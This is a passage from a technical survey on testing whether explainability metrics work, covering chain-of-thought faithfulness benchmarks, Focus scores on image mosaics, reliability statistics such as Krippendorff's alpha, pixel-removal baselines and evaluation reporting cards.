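Experts can also create known cases by labelling real reasoning. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) contains over 1,000 chains of thought from four language models. Experts labelled each one as faithful or unfaithful and marked the steps that support their verdict. The paper uses these labels to compare eleven methods for detecting unfaithful reasoning. These texts are more realistic than prepared explanations, but the labels are less certain. Although experts can spot a step that doesn't lead to the answer, they can't tell whether a coherent argument was the model's real reason.

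Planting a hint in the prompt gives the tester more control. If a model changes its answer from A to B when the prompt suggests B, the hint clearly influenced it. The Biasing Features metric counts a chain of thought as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava objected in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) that this confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. They found that other metrics scored many of the rejected chains of thought as faithful, more than half of them in some models. But the diagnosticity of these kinds of metrics is in doubt, so the disagreement doesn't show which result is right.

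Even deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint is difficult. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, describes an experiment in which Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases. The resulting faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to sycophancy, agreement between two of the methods was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes validating faithfulness measures as an open problem.

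Hints could also supply pairs for a diagnosticity test. For each question where the hint changes the answer, the tester would write two explanations of equal length, one that names the hint as a reason and one that names a reason absent from the prompt and irrelevant to the question. The first should score higher. Both explanations would name a cause, so the test would not penalise an explanation merely for leaving something out. The tester should also include questions where the hint has no effect. For these, the explanation that names the hint is false too, and a metric that still scores it higher is only measuring whether the explanation matches the prompt.

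## Deciding whether a metric has passed

An expected-score test almost never produces exactly the predicted number. If the expected score is 0.5, a tester who gets 0.51 has to decide whether that is close enough, and one who gets 0.7 has to find out whether the metric caused the error.

### How close is close enough

Scores vary between mosaics, so their mean is uncertain. The standard error measures this uncertainty and equals the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of their number. The true mean usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one. The table applies this to four Focus scores that Arias-Duart and colleagues published. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

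| Explanation method, network and photographs | Mosaics | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, VGG16, cats and dogs | 200 | 0.5035 | 0.0854 | 0.0060 | 0.491 to 0.516 |
| Integrated Gradients, VGG16, cats and dogs | 200 | 0.5108 | 0.0849 | 0.0060 | 0.499 to 0.523 |
| SmoothGrad, AlexNet, museum artworks | 2,900 | 0.4962 | 0.0515 | 0.0010 | 0.494 to 0.498 |
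| Integrated Gradients, VGG16, ImageNet | 10,000 | 0.5637 | 0.0924 | 0.0009 | 0.562 to 0.566 |

SmoothGrad's score on cats and dogs can't be distinguished from the chance level of 0.5. Integrated Gradients' score on ImageNet is almost certainly above chance but weak, since Grad-CAM scored 0.84 on the same network and dataset.

Statistical significance is a poor criterion. On the artworks, for example, SmoothGrad's mean is about four standard errors below 0.5, so a significance test would reject the prediction of 0.5 even though the difference is only 0.004.

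It is better to choose a tolerance in advance, for example 0.48 to 0.52. The metric passes if the whole likely range is inside the tolerance and fails if it is entirely outside. If the range crosses a limit, the result is undecided and the tester needs more mosaics. If the prediction had been 0.5 in all four rows, the results would be pass, undecided, pass and fail. About 340 mosaics would be enough to settle the undecided case if the mean and standard deviation stayed the same.

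The tolerance should depend on what the metric is for. An error of 0.02 is small compared with the gap between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, which scored 0.84 and 0.63 with VGG16 on ImageNet, but it is ten times the gap between Grad-CAM and LRP on ResNet-18, which scored 0.879 and 0.881.

These standard errors are probably somewhat too small, because they are calculated as if the mosaics were independent. Ten thousand mosaics need 40,000 photographs, and ImageNet's validation set has only 50,000, so random drawing uses many photographs more than once. One odd photograph can then affect several scores. Even if the true standard error were five times as large, Integrated Gradients would still be about 14 standard errors above chance on ImageNet. For the artworks, doubling the standard error would halve the distance from chance, from four standard errors to two. To estimate the true standard error,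 a tester can leave out one photograph at a time, together with every mosaic that contains it, and see how much the mean changes.

The number of mosaics needed also depends on the explanation method. An explanation that marks one random pixel scores either 0 or 1 on each mosaic, so its scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. A tester would need more than 2,500 mosaics to confirm that the mean score is within 0.02 of chance.

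### Two measures of agreement

A mean close to the prediction doesn't show whether the metric is consistent from one image to the next. Tomsett and colleagues borrowed three checks for this from psychological testing, treating each image as a rater who scores several explanation methods.

- **Inter-rater reliability** is high if the metric ranks the explanation methods in the same order on every image.
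- **Inter-method reliability** is high if the explanation methods get their high and low scores on the same images.
- **Internal consistency** is high if different metrics for the same property agree.

Suppose a metric gives three explanation methods these invented scores:

| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Mosaic 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Mosaic 3 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

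Krippendorff's alpha measures whether the rows agree on the ranking of the methods. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality metrics for medical AI, gives the full formula, which has the form

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means random rankings, and a negative value means systematic disagreement.

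In the example, method A has the ranks 1, 1 and 2, method B has 2, 2 and 1, and method C is always third. The average squared difference between two ranks of the same method is 4/9, which is $D_o$. The average over all pairs of the nine ranks in the table is 1.5, which is $D_e$. Alpha is therefore 1 − (4/9)/1.5 = 0.70. If mosaic 3 had reversed the order completely, alpha would be −0.19.

Spearman's rho compares two columns. It is the correlation between two sets of ranks and, if there are no ties, equals

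$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of mosaic $i$ and $n$ is the number of mosaics. Method A scores highest on mosaic 1, then 2, then 3. For method B, the order is 2, 1, 3. The rank differences are 1, 1 and 0, so rho is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. For methods B and C, it is −1. The metric therefore ranks the methods fairly consistently, although the methods disagree about which mosaics are difficult.

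There is no strict minimum for an acceptable alpha. Tomsett and colleagues say researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), a study in which people rated interventions by automatic emergency brakes, counts 0.67 to 0.80 as acceptable and anything above 0.80 as strong.

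### Reliability of the pixel-removal metrics

Tomsett and colleagues ran these checks on their CIFAR-10 network with all 10,000 test images. They compared four explanation methods and an edge map, which does not depend on the network. The table shows alpha for three metrics, with AOPC measured after 100 removals.

| Metric | Average colour, with edge map | Average colour, without | Random colours, with edge map | Random colours, without |
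|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most important pixels first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least important pixels first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Even the highest alpha, 0.48, is well below 0.65, and it is partly due to the edge map, a dummy explanation that AOPC consistently ranked low. Adding an obviously bad explanation to a comparison can raise alpha without improving the metric, so testers should report alpha calculated without the dummy explanations.

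When alpha is low, the method with the best average is often not the best one for a particular image. The average ranking can still be useful, because an average over 10,000 images can be precise even if the individual rankings vary widely.

Inter-method reliability was higher for AOPC than for faithfulness correlation. For AOPC with the most important pixels perturbed first, the average rho between explanation methods was 0.47 to 0.67 without the edge map. For faithfulness correlation, it was 0.13 to 0.18.

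Internal consistency was low. The correlation between the faithfulness correlation metric and AOPC with the most important pixels removed first ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for sensitivity analysis, which uses the size of the gradient. The two versions of AOPC had a correlation of 0.77 for SHAP. A high score is good on one version and bad on the other, so if the published correlations use the raw scores, as seems likely, the images with the best SHAP scores on one version tended to have the worst on the other. This is probably because the network's confidence drops on some images whichever pixels the tester removes. Both scores would then partly measure how fragile the network's prediction is.

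These results are from one small network, but recent studies have found similar disagreement. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that process documents, compared how faithfulness metrics rank explanation methods. Two of the metrics gave rankings unrelated to those of any other metric. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) calls two criteria rank non-equivalent if they rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders.

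*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) tested metrics for explanations of which inputs make a model uncertain. On wine quality data, one metric ranked the explanation methods very consistently, with an average rho of 0.86 between samples. Yet its scores were almost uncorrelated with those of another metric intended for the same property. A metric can therefore be very consistent and still measure something different from another metric with the same purpose.

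The study also included an expected-score test. Its explanations are valid only if the explanation method gives the same result every time. SHAP and LIME do not, because they rely on random sampling. Schiller and colleagues predicted that good metrics would give these two methods worse scores than the other three. Most did, but relative input stability, which measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, ranked SHAP best. SHAP's explanations were so unstable that repeated runs on the same input produced almost unrelated rankings. The same metric also ranked the methods inconsistently from sample to sample, with an average rho of 0.14, so both tests count against it.

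### Why agreement can be high when scores are at chance

Fresz and colleagues calculated alpha for cats with sports cars and for the two breeds of mountain dog. The table shows their results for the four explanation methods that give both positive and negative importance.

| Metric | ResNet50, cats and cars | ResNet50, dogs | VGG11, cats and cars | VGG11, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (Focus score) | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
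| Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| F1 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Specificity | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

The explanations were expected to score at chance on the dogs, so there are no real differences in quality to rank, and a sound metric should produce low agreement. Precision's alpha of 0.24 therefore supports it as a metric, while sensitivity's 0.98 needs an explanation, even though alpha alone would make sensitivity look excellent and precision poor.

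The likely explanation is the balance of positive and negative importance. Fresz and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their definitions. At chance, sensitivity equals $p$, the share of a map's importance that is positive. This share depends mostly on the explanation method. B-cos maps are mostly positive, so sensitivity will rank B-cos above Integrated Gradients on nearly every dog mosaic, whether or not either method distinguishes the breeds. Precision doesn't depend on $p$. On the dogs, it varies around 0.5 from mosaic to mosaic and ranks the methods almost at random.

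The other rows fit this explanation. Accuracy has a chance level of 0.5 whatever $p$ is, and its agreement drops sharply on the dogs, as precision's does. Specificity has a chance level of $1-p$, and its alpha stays high. F1 is in between, probably because its chance level changes less with $p$, so small random differences can change the ranking more easily.

A fair comparison of the metrics' reliability would first remove the effect of $p$. At chance, sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 for any $p$, so a tester can use

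$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

which medical researchers call Youden's index. It is 0 for an uninformative map. If the high alpha on the dogs comes only from $p$, it should fall sharply when the tester ranks the methods by $J$ instead.

The correlations between explanation methods are also easy to misread. On the dogs, the precision scores of Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ with ResNet50 had a rho close to 1. On the cats and cars, the highest value for any pair of methods was 0.54, and most were near 0. Fresz and colleagues suggest that the breeds look clearly different in a few of the dog mosaics, which then score well with several methods. Alternatively, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ may both highlight the most prominent dog, so that precision rises whenever that dog belongs to the target class.

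To find out which is right, a tester can explain the same mosaic for each breed in turn. If the map stays the same, the two precision scores add up to 1. If the network clearly distinguishes the breeds and the explanation reflects this, both scores should be above 0.5.

### Four causes of a miss

Suppose the mosaics of cats and cars should score at least 0.9 for "tabby" and the mean is 0.55. There are four possible causes:

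- **The model** may be unable to recognise cats.
- **The explanation method** may misrepresent what the model does.
- **The assumption about the evidence** may be wrong, because something in the car photographs also speaks for "tabby".
- **The metric** may have a faulty formula or a programming error.

Checking the model's accuracy, as Fresz and colleagues advise, separates the model from the other causes, but separating all four takes two more controls.

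One control is to score maps made by hand, without a model. A map with all its importance on the cats must score exactly 1, a uniform map 0.5, and a map with all its importance on the cars 0. The other control is to replace the cars with something neutral, such as photographs of a blank wall, and check whether the model's output for "tabby" falls. The tester should use the raw output rather than the probability, which may rise simply because the outputs for car classes fall.

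| Cause of the miss | Hand-made maps | Model on single photographs | Output for "tabby" without the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Wrong score | Accurate | Unchanged |
| Model | Correct score | Inaccurate | Not informative |
| Assumption | Correct score | Accurate | Falls |
| Explanation method | Correct score | Accurate | Unchanged |

The hand-made maps distinguish a fault in the metric from one in the model, the assumption or the explanation method. Single photographs distinguish a fault in the model from one in the assumption or the explanation method, and replacing the cars distinguishes between the last two. The tester should run all three controls even if the first reveals a fault, because there may be more than one.

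If the explanation method seems to be the cause, running a different method on the same mosaics is a useful check, as comparing Integrated Gradients with Grad-CAM on the cats and dogs showed.

Each control has limits. Hand-made maps can reveal programming errors in a metric, but they can't show that a correctly programmed metric measures the wrong thing. For example, faithfulness correlation gives a correct explanation the worst possible score when two inputs can replace each other, and detecting this flaw requires a model whose correct explanation is known. The photographs of a wall may themselves affect the output. Rao and colleagues' networks with separate heads avoid this problem because the cars have no connection to the output being explained.

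Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours of small patches in images of handwritten digits and expected the explanations to rank those patches as more important for the model's uncertainty. For all the explanation methods, the patches became less important on average. Since every method differed from the expected result in the same direction, the assumption that inverting a patch makes it a source of uncertainty may be wrong. Measuring how the model's uncertainty changes when each patch is inverted would test this directly.

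### When two faults cancel out

Two faults can also combine to produce the predicted score by accident. If ResNet50 tells the mountain dogs apart by the snow behind one breed, a faithful explanation would score close to 1, so the prediction of 0.5 is wrong. But if the explanation method also produces only noise, the mean score is 0.5 and the metric appears to pass.

This could easily happen with Integrated Gradients, which scored only slightly above 0.5 even on the cats and cars. As with the randomised networks, a result at chance level supports the metric only if the same explanation method scored well where a high score was expected.

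Programming errors can cancel out too. An explanation method's code might reverse the sign of every importance value while the metric's code counts negative values as positive. The score is then correct until somebody uses the metric with another explanation method. Testing the metric on hand-made maps would reveal its error immediately.

### A pass applies only to the settings tested

Metrics that remove pixels depend on what the tester puts in their place, which the literature calls the baseline. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested 11 baselines, including black, average colours, random noise and shuffled pixels. They examined two metrics:

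- **Deletion** replaces the most important pixels first and adds up the model's output after each step. A lower score is better.
- **Insertion** starts with an image that contains only the baseline and restores the most important pixels first. A higher score is better.

Deletion's ranking of more than 15 explanation methods for a ResNet50 changed considerably with the baseline in a test on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs.

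The cause is not random error, and it appears even in the simplest models. In a linear model, where each input $x_i$ has a weight $w_i$, replacing the input with a value $r_i$ lowers the output by

$$w_i(x_i - r_i)$$

A tester who predicts which explanation should score best has to include the baseline, the values that replace the inputs, in the prediction. For example, suppose $f = 3a + 2b$ with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$. If the baseline is 0 for both inputs, replacing $a$ lowers the output by 3 and replacing $b$ lowers it by 4, so the best explanation ranks $b$ first. If the baseline is the dataset's average, say 0 for $a$ and 1.5 for $b$, the drops are 3 and 1, so the best explanation ranks $a$ first.

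Picard and colleagues prove that with a baseline of 0, the best order for a linear model follows $w_i x_i$, which favours gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. They also claim that when the tester adds random noise between 0 and 1, the best order starts with the largest weight, but their definitions imply the opposite. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to an input with a positive weight raises the output. With weights of 3 and 1 and both inputs at 1, the average outputs are 5.5 and then 6 when the tester starts with the larger weight, and 4.5 and then 6 when the tester starts with the smaller. The second order gets the better Deletion score because its outputs are lower. Their main conclusion, that the best explanation depends on the baseline, still holds.

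Insertion ranked the methods more consistently on the ResNet50, but this may not be a strength. About 80 per cent of the Insertion score came from images unlike the network's training data. Picard and colleagues suggest that the metric therefore gives higher scores to explanations that quickly restore a normal-looking image. On a vision transformer, the Insertion ranking was less stable. Subtracting the Deletion score from the Insertion score, which other researchers had proposed as a remedy, also gave rankings that changed with the baseline.

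A good baseline should remove information without making the image look unnatural, and none of the existing ones did both well. The network even recognised classes with high confidence in some images containing only the baseline. Filling in the removed parts with an image generator can put the information back. For example, if a classifier recognises huskies by snow, the generator may replace the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead propose computing a baseline for each model by searching for an image that produces no activity in the layer before the output. This baseline achieved a better compromise, but each metric still needs to be tested with the baseline people will use.

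Testers who try many settings may also be tempted to report only the one that passed. If a faulty metric has a 5 per cent chance of passing by accident with each of 11 independent baselines, it has a 43 per cent chance of passing with at least one. Results with different baselines are usually related, so the real figure would be lower, but testers should still report every setting they tried.

Mosaics need no baseline, but the explanation methods have their own settings. Arias-Duart and colleagues, for instance, used a black image as the starting point for Integrated Gradients, and a miss with that starting point might not occur with another.

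### What to report

Gipiškis and Kurasova propose an evaluation card with four parts. The first names the metric and the property it is meant to measure. The second lists its assumptions and the kinds of model and data it applies to. The third covers the available code, the validation evidence, known failures and ways to get a high score without a better explanation. The fourth describes the metric's relation to other metrics, including which one takes priority when their results conflict.

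Every card should include whether a high or a low score is good. Their completed card for Deletion omits this, and its entries are written as if a high score were good, whereas Picard and colleagues define a lower score as better.

The card includes evidence on sensitivity, stability and correlation with related metrics, but has no separate entry for expected-score tests. Such an entry would be easy to add and should contain the prediction and the reason for it, the tolerance, the settings, the mean with its standard error, and the results of the controls. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes a reporting checklist for explanation methods and recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree.

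For precision on the mountain dogs with ResNet50, the published information would fill such an entry as follows:

| Entry | Published information |
|---|---|
| Predicted score | Nearly random, with no range given |
| Reason | The network can't separate the breeds |
| Result | Clearly lower than for cats and cars, shown as box plots |
| Agreement between mosaics | Alpha of 0.24 for four explanation methods |
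| Check of the model | Accuracy on mosaics that contain both breeds, but not on single photographs |
| Hand-made maps | None reported |

The evidence is enough to confirm that the dogs score lower than the cats and cars, but not to decide whether precision returned the correct value for the dogs.
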